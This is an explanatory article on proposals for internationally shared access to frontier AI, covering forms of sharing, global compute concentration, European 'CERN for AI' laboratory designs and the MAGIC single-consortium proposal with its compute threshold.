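# Proposals for internationally shared access to frontier AI

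## What it means to share a frontier AI system between countries

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build such models, nearly all of them in the United States or China, and those companies and their governments largely decide who else may use the models. Proposals for internationally shared access would let more countries jointly use, own or govern the most capable systems. The best-known proposal would create a joint public laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre near Geneva. Another would allow only a multinational consortium to build the most advanced systems. A UN advisory body has recommended a network and a fund for countries that lack the means to use AI. A fourth approach gives foreign governments and researchers access to models that companies have already built.

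Benefit sharing means passing on the results or income of AI to countries that did not develop it, with or without access to the model itself. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups the reasons for it into economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (some influence over a technology on which a country will depend) and geopolitics. As a geopolitical example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists benefit sharing and a joint research programme among the inducements that might persuade states to sign a safety treaty.

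*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains two different justifications for sharing. One is that everyone bears some of the risk of AI development, so everyone should have some of the benefit. The other is that sharing is one side of a bargain, as in the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty that can crudely be read as payment for genetic resources. If the leading countries owe the benefits to everyone, a state with nothing to offer has as good a claim as any other, whereas benefits given as payment go to states whose cooperation someone needs and can stop when the cooperation stops.

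### The basic terms

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers that determine its output. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and offer hosted access, in which the user sends a request over the internet and the server returns an answer. The owner can monitor, limit or end this use.

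Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. A model's scale is often measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 AI supercomputers, lists Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the leading one in March 2025. Colossus had 200,000 AI chips and $7 billion worth of hardware, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, about as much as 250,000 households use. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their hardware cost doubled every year. If that trend continues, a group of countries that wanted its own frontier machine would face a hardware cost that doubles every year.

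Some of the proposals extend beyond present models to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. All of them have to deal with AI being dual-use, or usable for both good and harm, just as knowledge of viruses can help make both vaccines and weapons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that systems that help discover drugs can also reinvent dangerous chemicals, and gives this as one reason why even an institution founded to spread AI might be unable to spread it widely.

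### What countries can share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things to share, which correspond to stages of production: the resources that go into AI, access to the finished systems, and the money AI generates. They add "sharing governance" as a possible fourth. Dividing the options more finely, into six ordered by how much control passes to the recipient, helps in comparing proposals.

The lowest level of sharing covers only results and income. A country may receive a drug that a model helped to find, or it may receive cash, which it can spend on whatever it needs most, including things unrelated to AI. The Windfall Clause, a scheme that Dennis and colleagues discuss, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits above some very high threshold. The recipient gains no control over the technology itself. The giver cannot take back money already spent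 or a discovery already published, but it can stop the next payment. Promises to give money also have a poor record. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

Hosted queries let the recipient use a model without the cost of building one, but they require an internet connection and some money. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, roughly a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access, and the $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Hosted access is also the easiest form to withdraw, since the owner need only close the account. Dennis and colleagues warned that a country might come to run its public services on a foreign model and then be told that it must adopt some policy to keep access. Dependence can do harm even without such a threat. In June 2026,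 European bodies lost access to an American model without notice (The Next Web, 2026).

The next form of sharing is the right to adapt a model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on the recipient's own data. A health ministry might fine-tune a model on local diseases, or a university on a language that the developer neglected. Adaptation is useful because most leading models work best in English. The owner can limit how far fine-tuning may change the model's behaviour. It can also avoid handing over the weights by running the fine-tuning on its own servers. The recipient then loses the adapted model when access ends, but keeps its data and whatever its staff have learned.

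Training compute lets the recipient train a model of its own choosing. A lender can reduce or cut off cloud access from one day to the next, whereas chips delivered to a data centre abroad stay there. In either case, the recipient can keep a model it has already trained and copied elsewhere after the loan ends. Compute alone may be of little use, though, because training also takes data and skilled people. Dennis and colleagues count this interdependence among the main obstacles to sharing any single resource. They also mention ways to keep some control over shared compute. Cloud providers could classify workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Controls built into the chips themselves would need much more research.

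A state that has a model's weights can run the model on its own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can change it at will, including its safeguards. This is the form of access closest to ownership, and for practical purposes it is irrevocable. Once the weights have spread, nobody can restrict their use or recall them if a danger comes to light. A developer could give the weights to a few governments under a promise of secrecy and later demand deletion, but deletion would be hard to prove because the weights can be copied in minutes. The developer still controls access to later models. Having this year's weights gives a state no claim to next year's, and a model can fall well behind the frontier in a year.

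The strongest form of sharing is a vote on how the system is built and used. Members with a vote could decide what the model trains on, which safeguards it has, who may use it and when to stop. Dennis and colleagues use "sharing governance" more loosely. They want developing countries represented in the international agreements that shape AI, which need not include authority over any particular model. How secure a vote is depends on the founding agreement and on where the computers are. If the data centre is in one member country and the others hold no copy of the weights, their votes count only as long as the host government respects them.

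The six forms of sharing cannot be strictly ranked, since a state could have a vote but no weights, or the weights of an open model but no vote. All six involve the same trade-off, because anything the provider can withdraw after misuse, it can also withdraw in a dispute over tariffs. A safety-minded owner will therefore prefer hosted access because it can be withdrawn, and a government worried about dependence will distrust it for the same reason.

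### Admitting states and admitting people

Every scheme has to make two decisions that are easy to run together: which states to admit, and which people within them.

A treaty or founding charter normally determines which states can join. It may treat them all alike, or it may create tiered membership, in which some member states get deeper access or more votes than others. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether states should get equal shares or shares based on population, and whether the least developed countries should get a larger share or earlier access.

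After a state is admitted, somebody must still choose which laboratories, ministries, firms or individuals can use the model. Under vetted access, users get sensitive capabilities only after their identity, institution and purpose have passed a check. For a shared pool of compute, Dennis and colleagues suggest that the criteria might include a user's location and whether the work would benefit low- and middle-income countries. Using the example of money, they also point out that letting the national government choose the recipients invites political interference, while choosing them from outside means that foreigners decide who gets what inside the country. Access to a model raises the same difficulty.

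A scheme for sharing a frontier AI system could include every African country and still reach very few people there. Hosted access through a programming interface mostly helps those who already have technical skills, and many people are not online. A study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47% of city dwellers in sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, compared with 12% of people in rural areas.

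Sharing a model safely requires separate decisions about governments and researchers. A trustworthy government cannot guarantee that every researcher in its universities is trustworthy, and vetting researchers helps little if the government itself wants the model for surveillance or weapons. A cruder test, such as citizenship, can replace both decisions. The American order of June 2026, according to a client summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, barred foreign nationals based on their citizenship alone.

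### How unevenly countries hold AI today

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, provides the figure that advocates of sharing cite most readily, which is that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. The figure is a proxy, according to a footnote, because most high-performance clusters lack GPUs, the chips on which most advanced AI runs, and are of limited use for training such models. The count also seems not to treat China as a developing country, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that China had 15% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025. The United States had about three-quarters, while Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific computing, had become marginal.

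Newer estimates measure AI chips directly and support the UN's point better than its own figure did. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips made in China. All other countries, rich and poor, share the remaining 18% or so. China's share may not have fallen from 15% to 10%, because the two estimates count different things. The gap between the United States and China is also large. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

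According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An agreement among governments to share frontier AI would therefore largely concern these companies' property.

Several poorer countries have cheap electricity, which data centres need in large amounts. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in computing services among 85 countries and finds that cheap power rarely makes a country competitive. Hardware accounts for most of the cost and sells at world prices, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20%. Slightly higher financing costs, or slightly less trust in a country's courts and data rules, is enough to cancel the advantage of cheap power. If Lokshin is right, compute will not move to poorer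 countries on its own, and a scheme that pays only for power stations and buildings would leave the harder problems of finance and trust unsolved.

To assess political influence, the UN body also counted the countries that were party to each of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's 2019 AI principles and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven countries were party to all of them (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and 118 to none. Of the 118, 48 were in the UN's African group, 44 were in its Asia-Pacific group and none were in the Western group. The choice of initiatives partly explains why those seven countries were party to all of them, because it includes a statement by the G7, whose members are the same seven countries. It doesn't explain why 118 countries were party to none, since other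 initiatives in the sample had wider membership.

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that sharing schemes may be redundant because people in poorer countries may already have access to AI. Prices per query were falling when they wrote, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and hardly anyone needs to train a model to benefit from one. The objection is strong against schemes that aim only to provide cheap everyday use. It is much weaker against the complaint about control, because even a well-served customer uses the model on terms that someone else can change.

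### Chronology

- July 2017: Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, calls for a CERN for AI in the *New York Times*.
- 2022 and 2023: Charlotte Stix, Ian Hogarth, Samuel Hammond, and Jason Hausenloy with Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis are among the writers whom *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites for the same idea.
- July 2023: Ho and colleagues publish four models for international AI institutions.
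- October 2023: The UN forms its High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence.
- September 2024: The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence issues its final report.
- 12 June 2026: The White House orders Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspends both for all users, as told in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

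## A joint public laboratory: the "CERN for AI"

Twelve European states founded CERN in the 1950s because none of them alone could match the research of the United States and the Soviet Union, and because their best scientists were leaving for America. Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories, see much the same situation in AI today and want the same remedy. Many others use the phrase "CERN for AI", but not always for the same kind of institution, and some of their plans depart from terms in CERN's founding treaty.

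### How CERN works

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a council of the member states sets policy, approves research programmes and adopts the budget. Each state has one vote but may send two delegates. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one delegate represents the government and the other represents the country's scientists. Most decisions need a simple majority, though the council aims for near-unanimity. Appointing a director-general requires a two-thirds majority of all members. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

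CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income. For 2026, CERN set Germany's share at 20.4%, France's at 13.0% (about 160 million Swiss francs) and Estonia's at 0.17%. Germany therefore pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, though each has one vote. The council can lower the contribution of a state with a low income per head. States that join later help pay for the machines that earlier members built.

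Every existing CERN member must consent before a new one can join. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members and 11 associate members. CERN dropped its geographical limits in 2010, and its associates now include Brazil, India and Pakistan. Associates pay less and receive less in return. They can attend council meetings, except closed sessions, but cannot vote. Japan and the United States are observers, a status CERN has usually given to states that helped pay for its infrastructure.

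Scientists can use the machines whether or not their country is a member. CERN had about 12,400 users at the end of 2024, of whom 7,704 worked at institutes in member states, 472 in China and 18 in Iran (CERN, 2025). Another 2,101 worked in the United States, more than in any member state, although the United States has no vote on the council. The council appoints a committee of scientists, chosen for their eminence regardless of nationality, to judge the scientific merit of proposed work. The institutes that build an experiment sign an agreement with CERN about what each will contribute, and their funding agencies pay most of the cost.

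Article II of the Convention has two other rules that are important for AI. CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and it must have no involvement in work for military requirements.

### One name for several institutions

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used her 2024 political guidelines to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Scientists and policy researchers have proposed different versions of a "CERN for AI" before and since.

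The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) wants the council to build on existing intergovernmental organisations like itself. EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025) cites their long practice of open science, open access and open data. CAIRNE, then called CLAIRE, had already called in *CERN for AI* for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure and for pre-competitive research and development. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a laboratory that can eventually build frontier models, guard the dangerous ones and sell licences to companies. A group of 29 researchers and policy specialists has proposed a partnership of middle powers whose precedents include CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

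All four would spend public money jointly. They part ways over what the money should produce, and over who may then have it.

### The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory

The think tank set out its plan in two reports. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) argued for the laboratory and estimated its cost. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposed its boards, membership and legal form. The laboratory would aim to develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up applications that benefit society. The think tank wants it to be able to advance the most powerful systems eventually, but not from the start, so in the early years members might share something well short of a frontier model.

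Juijn and colleagues base their case on how companies choose their research. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI trustworthy, so any ambitious attempt may fail. Companies mostly avoid that risk and copy one another, so if their common approach fails, it will fail for all of them. A public laboratory could instead run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about what they cannot do, or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. This is a strong argument for public research, but the case for a frontier-sized computer also depends on the premise that any approach that works will need very large amounts of compute before it can compete. Juijn and colleagues support this premise with the finding that models of many kinds improve predictably with scale.

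Their budget is €30–35 billion over three years. The worked example comes to €31.5 billion:

- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which holds two AI chips
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical plant
- €5 billion for the connections between chips
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 each per year
- €1.5 billion for energy
- €1 billion for other operations

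These figures are based on 2024 chip prices and cluster sizes, so the sum may no longer be enough to operate near the frontier. Most of the money would come from the EU, national governments and selected companies. The laboratory would raise more from licences, company funding for particular programmes and renting out spare compute.

#### Who would run it

Each member country would appoint one political representative to a governing board. Unlike at CERN, votes would depend partly on how much a country had invested, and the Commission might hold a tie-breaking seat. The board would appoint the executive director, decide on new members and approve the release of major models. CERN members also each send a scientist as a second delegate, but Petropoulos and colleagues deliberately left scientists off this board. They argue that AI has become so political that a neutral-looking board would only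 encourage governments to exert influence covertly.

Experts would sit on two advisory boards instead. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish part of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on the training and release of large models and check whether the management was following its own safety rules. For five to seven years, programme directors under the management would have wide freedom to hire, award grants and choose partners, much as their counterparts do at DARPA, the American defence research agency. At least a quarter of staff spending and compute would go to basic research on reliability, because the designers fear that quick commercial wins would otherwise absorb those resources.

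The think tank commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing models for the laboratory's legal form. The comparison favoured a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It can take public and private money, develop commercial products and admit non-EU countries. It is also quick to set up. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN's Convention, by contrast, entered into force over two and a half years after the first agreement of February 1952.

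EuroHPC is a less encouraging precedent for hiring. According to EU auditors cited by Petropoulos and colleagues, it had only 36 staff, which it blamed partly on a shortage of specialists. The proposed laboratory would need 3,000 people, many of whom could earn more in California. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that earlier Joint Undertakings chose their restrictive hiring rules and that a new one need not adopt them.

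#### Which states could join, and what they would see

The founders would be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. An existing member would sponsor each later applicant and handle the talks. Admission could then require a supermajority of the full members and another of the founders, who would agree on the exact threshold. The criteria might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with a stricter standard for full members than for partial ones. The board could suspend a member's vote, cut its access to sensitive technology or expel it, for instance for passing on technology without permission.

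Every member would have to pay, and full members would pay much more than the others. Petropoulos and colleagues propose no reduced rate for poor countries, although CERN allows one. Juijn and colleagues suggest dividing the proceeds in a way that favours small members, but small countries can be rich, as Luxembourg is.

Access would then depend on two tiers of a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The scale runs from SL1 (enough to stop amateurs) to SL5 (possibly enough to stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states). Together, the two reports divide the laboratory's work roughly as follows.

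| | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Most research, including interpretability; everyday applications | Models above a risk threshold; some defensive technology; a unit that assesses AI threats |
| Protection | SL1–2 | SL3–4 |
| Full members | Access | Access, if the government meets strict cybersecurity standards |
| Partial members | Non-sensitive research and products that run in the cloud | None |
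| Companies and universities | Access as partners, by licence or through hosted models | Very little; in-house teams do the work |

The laboratory could turn away a company, even one from a full-member country, if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government or appeared on a European sanctions list. Universities and companies from non-member countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules. Individual researchers might need a clearance, and programme directors would choose their own partners, but neither report specifies who would check applicants, what would disqualify them or whether they could appeal a rejection.

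#### Releasing the models

Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory release models in three stages as they become more dangerous. It would publish the early models for anyone to download. Once a model was too risky for that, qualified companies could license its weights in return for funding. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights and offer only hosted access.

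The middle stage is the weakest. Once a company holds the weights, a licence lets the laboratory sue after damage is done but not prevent it. The designers also do not define a "qualified" company. They would prefer the laboratory to earn income by licensing models to trusted companies rather than by serving customers itself, so a laboratory short of funds would have a reason to judge a borderline model fit for licensing.

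The management and the Scaling and Deployment Board would write a safety framework that sets the limits, and the governing board would approve it. The framework would start from the voluntary ones of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A second document would set out in advance how oversight should tighten as models improve, for instance through wider security clearances. Neither document exists yet, so the proposal so far specifies only how protections against misuse would be decided.

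The provisions against theft are more concrete. Juijn and colleagues want central storage of weights, inspections of the data centres, limits on which employees can access a model, integrity tests for staff and a programme to detect theft by insiders. They expect attackers with budgets of roughly $1 million to $10 million. They put off SL5, which is meant for billion-dollar operations by leading states, until the research becomes more valuable. This delay is risky, since a foreign intelligence service could steal the first valuable model before the better protection was ready.

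### A partnership of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) bases its case on dependence rather than on the shortcomings of company research. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Hoos of CAIRNE. It is written for "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and compute but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

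Such a country, they argue, has four options. It can buy access to closed American or Chinese models, but the supplier can then cut it off. It can use open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones. It can back a national company, at great expense and probably without catching up. Or it can build a model jointly with other countries. In June 2026, European users were cut off from an American model, which was very close to what they had feared from the first option.

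Open-weight models are the more serious rival to the plan from Abecassis and colleagues, because they cost little and nobody can switch them off. The plan's proponents say these models trail the frontier by three months for some capabilities, though elsewhere they give more than six. Their best reply is that the releases may stop. Once open models become useful for making weapons, they argue, security agencies in the countries that produce them will press developers to stop publishing them, and everyone who relied on the next release will be stranded. Licences may also rule out military use, as Meta's does for most purposes. The argument depends on a forecast about two governments, but a country that waited to see whether the forecast came true would have no time left to build an alternative.

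Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership could succeed because of its pooled supercomputers, pooled data and, above all, people. They count 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers as either coming from or working in a country other than the United States and China. This overstates the talent readily available to the partnership, because the 87 would include, for example, a Canadian who has spent twenty years at a company in San Francisco and would have to be persuaded to move.

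The *Blueprint*'s only guidance on choosing members is its definition of a bridge power. It names no founders and includes no vote on admission, political conditions or procedure for expulsion. Participants could range from founding members to research partners, subject to "national security risks" that the paper does not specify. It also has no rule for admitting researchers. Companies in member countries would get cheap, guaranteed access to the joint models, probably through licences, and members that contributed more might get more access. A note leaves the main decision about access to the founders, who could license the models, host them centrally, publish them or combine these options.

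The memo contains no provisions against misuse beyond a general commitment to responsible development. To prevent theft, it recommends keeping as little of the computing as possible in non-member states or under foreign ownership, and having the agreement protect the intellectual property that members already hold. Partners would share the industrial secrets they develop together. The memo does not discuss how to guard the weights, perhaps because this seemed premature in a short document that tries not to constrain the founders. But a government deciding whether to join would want to know whether its partners could leak the model.

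The authors observe in the notes that a single state can easily keep its AI to itself, whereas members of a joint laboratory with different interests would find it harder to agree on withholding a model from everyone else. They count this as an advantage because it favours wider access, but the same disagreement would also make it harder to withhold a dangerous model.

### CAIRNE's version, and what the Commission has built

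Hoos and Irgens want something closer to the original. They name six features that in their view made CERN succeed:

1. An international treaty established it.
2. It is independent of companies, single governments and bodies such as the Commission, and takes only public money.
3. Each member sends both a scientific and a political delegate.
4. Its funding is large and lasts for decades.
5. It brings people, money and equipment together in one place.
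6. Scientists come for a time and then take what they have learned back to their home institutions.

The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would fail the first three. It would be an EU body that takes company money, the Commission might have a vote, and its board would have no scientific delegates. Petropoulos and colleagues would answer that Europe cannot wait the years a treaty takes. Hoos and Irgens could fairly reply that CERN's treaty took a few years to conclude and has protected its budget for seventy years.

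The sixth feature makes CAIRNE's version the more open one. Researchers from all over Europe would spend time at the centre, and their home laboratories and companies would benefit when they returned. But the viewpoint gives no rule for choosing them. The founding states would be "a coalition of EU member states and like-minded countries", and it doesn't say how to decide which countries are like-minded. Companies would have no control and put in no money, but Hoos and Irgens leave open whether they could use the results. They do not mention misuse or theft. That omission might be tolerable if the centre did only basic research, but if it built frontier models, visitors returning home would be the easiest way for its secrets to get out.

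Hoos and Irgens complain that the Commission has used the name "CERN for AI" without creating the institution. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, von der Leyen said that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since described the AI gigafactories, a set of very large computing centres in several countries, as akin to one. It has said the same of its programme of AI for science, which includes the RAISE pilot (Resource for AI Science in Europe). Hoos and Irgens describe that programme as largely a bundle of calls for proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund.

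The gigafactories follow the smaller AI factories, which extend EuroHPC's supercomputers for start-ups and academic researchers. In 2024 the Commission announced €800 million over three years for new AI infrastructure at EuroHPC. Spending on computing equipment was capped at €400 million per factory, which Petropoulos and colleagues estimated would buy about 5,000 superchips. Their own laboratory would need 200,000 of them. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, and valued the EU's commitments to the gigafactories and its public supercomputers at over €20 billion. By then the German supercomputer Jupiter was running with 24,000 chips, and a large French machine, Alice Recoque, was due in 2026.

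Five such gigafactories would hold at least 500,000 AI chips. The laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations proposed in 2024 would have had 400,000, counting each superchip as two. If the gigafactories open as planned, Europe will have bought roughly the hardware the Centre asked for, but at separate sites and without a common research staff, a shared model or a council of states to decide who may use it. This supports Hoos and Irgens's objection, at least about the institution. By early 2026, the Commission had paid for computers and research grants, but Hoos and Irgens judged that none of its initiatives followed the CERN model.

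### How far the comparison with CERN holds

Hoos and Irgens' six features do not include the duty to publish or the ban on military work, the two parts of the Convention that would be hardest to carry over to frontier AI.

CERN can publish its results because they are of little use to an army or a criminal. A frontier model may help its user to attack computer networks or design a pathogen, and publishing the weights gives that help to everyone. The Convention's security exception covers information that a member state holds and prefers not to share. Juijn and colleagues' upper tier would have to keep the laboratory's own results secret, which the exception was not meant to allow.

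The proposals also depart from CERN's ban on military work. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits to members, and Juijn and colleagues want AI that can help Europe respond to cyberwarfare. Governments would probably not pay tens of billions without benefits of this kind. But a laboratory with a defence purpose cannot follow CERN in admitting researchers on scientific merit, including those from institutes in China and Iran.

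Even CERN cut ties with Russian institutions in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. About 350 Russian scientists lost their places, according to The Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes*, though Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's experiments, told Physics Today that the debate had been about whether to cooperate with institutes that supported the war and did military and dual-use work. The expulsion posed little risk to CERN's remaining members, because the departing scientists could not take the accelerator with them and took away only what CERN would have published anyway. A state expelled from an AI laboratory could leave with a copy of the model's weights, and expulsion would then only keep it from getting the next model.

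The comparison works better for the way CERN shares its equipment. A physicist from a country with no vote can propose an experiment, pass a review and work with the machine's data, but the machine stays at CERN. Hosted access to an AI model is much the same. An AI laboratory could also separate the states that govern it from the scientists who use it. It could copy CERN's review committee too, but that committee judges only scientific merit, so someone would also need to assess whether the proposed work was dangerous.

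It also works for much of the research that the Centre for Future Generations puts in its lower tier. Studies of why models fail, or of how to look inside them, are mostly safe to publish and useful to every country. A laboratory that did only this research could adopt the Convention almost unchanged, including its open results, visiting scientists and ban on military work. Its members would share a great deal of knowledge about AI, but they would still depend on companies for access to the frontier models those companies own.

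## A single international AGI project

The laboratories modelled on CERN would exist alongside companies such as OpenAI and Google, which could still build whatever they liked. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) instead proposes giving one international body the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would make such work illegal everywhere else. Miotti, in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, calls the same body the Multilateral AGI Consortium.

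Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing a finished model may come too late, because a system could acquire dangerous abilities during training. They say somebody must therefore watch every very large training run and be able to stop it, and they conclude that all such runs must take place in one central facility. Such monitoring doesn't require a single facility, however, since inspectors with the power to stop a run could also work inside several companies. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) gives a better reason for a monopoly, which is that a laboratory without rivals can take its time.

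### The four features of MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

Exclusivity depends on a global ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. Member states would order cloud providers to refuse such runs and would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. That may be true for rented computers, but Google trains frontier models in its own data centres and would have to report on itself. In the longer run, members would also track chips, perhaps through a central directory, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. The paper cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, that probably about 30 actors could assemble enough chips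 to train a leading model.

Because of its focus on safety, the consortium would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and look for designs that do as much but are easier to understand and have known limits. If it could prove these safe, it would slowly move on to more capable ones; otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for such designs, but they point to human beings as an example of human-level intelligence that does not single-handedly wipe out humanity. The safety programme depends on the ban because they expect safer designs to be slower and less profitable, and so to lose to unsafe ones in an open market.

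Security would be close to that of a nuclear weapons site. Sensitive computers would not be connected to the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for disclosing secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects. The site would be in a neutral country, and the paper suggests Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can be kept secret. However, Soviet spies inside that project passed the design of the bomb to Moscow.

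The last feature is collective support, meaning a treaty that any state may join and that benefits all members. The United States and China might lead it with a first group of supporters. The founders would have to promise early and credibly that all other states could take part, partly for fairness and partly because a ban would not work if many states stayed outside it.

### Who takes part, and what they receive

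Membership has two layers. Participation in the ban is broad, and participation in the most advanced research is narrow. The process for choosing researchers would have to consider four things:

- whether they have the necessary expertise
- whether they have conflicts of interest
- whether they pass security checks
- how far the team as a whole can represent different countries

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would select the scientists or what happens when the criteria conflict, as they will if the best-qualified candidates come mostly from two or three countries. A state could be a full member without having any of its scientists on the project. They argue that such a state would still want to join, for the economic benefits and for a safer world.

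Members would receive the benefits in stages. At first the consortium would build narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A medical discovery costs almost nothing to pass on, so the consortium could share it with every member after verifying that its release posed no safety risk. General-purpose systems would follow only if the consortium judged them safe enough. Member states might then use them to automate much of their economies. The paper says the gains would have to be divided equitably but gives no formula for doing so.

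Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to vet even its safety research before sharing it with other researchers, including those in member countries. For example, a technique for getting the same performance from a much smaller model would make the model easier to understand and control, but anyone who applied it to the largest existing model would get a far more powerful one. This poses a problem for the more open laboratories modelled on CERN, whose proponents assume that most work on trustworthy AI can be published. Some versions of MAGIC would at least include a "compute bank", which researchers elsewhere could use remotely while its operators monitored their use.

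For most countries, joining would mean giving up the right to build frontier models in return for vetted results, a share of any income and some influence over the project. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that including more countries may directly weaken security, and they propose the two layers to ease this conflict. The arrangement works if the states outside the research trust those inside. A government whose nationals all failed the security checks would have to rely on the insiders' judgment of what was too dangerous to release, and it would have no research programme of its own to check that judgment.

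The paper explicitly leaves aside whether the ban is politically feasible and what laws would enforce it. It suggests only that the United States and a few other countries could impose national bans first and build a treaty on them. Under Miotti's proposal in *Taking control*, states that joined would get technical expertise, and states that did not would face export controls on chips and perhaps sanctions. These proposals leave open whether great powers would give up a decisive technology to an international body, as the Baruch Plan of 1946 asked them to do with atomic energy.

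### The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds for the total compute used in a training run. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", a developer would face mandatory reporting, monitoring and audits by its own government. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP, states would prohibit training runs by default, and only MAGIC could conduct them.

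*Taking control* calls the two thresholds a danger threshold and a moratorium threshold, and requires more of companies whose models fall between them. These companies would have to produce positive evidence that the risk of extinction was acceptably low, although Miotti concedes that experts do not yet know how to do this. A moratorium threshold set too high would let someone build AGI outside the consortium, while one set too low would delay harmless work. (The paper accidentally swaps these consequences.) Miotti settles on 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the scale of ChatGPT at the time, because AI was already matching people on difficult exams, some experts expected AGI within a few years, and the great majority of AI development used far less compute.

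A short calculation shows how low that limit is. The size of a language model is its number of parameters, another name for its weights. Developers count its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more operations. This gives a common rule of thumb:

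training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the result is

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about six times the limit. With the same amount of text, the largest legal model would have about 11 billion parameters.

In 2024, the year after the proposal, Meta and others published open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters. A ban on training would not affect the copies that people have already downloaded.

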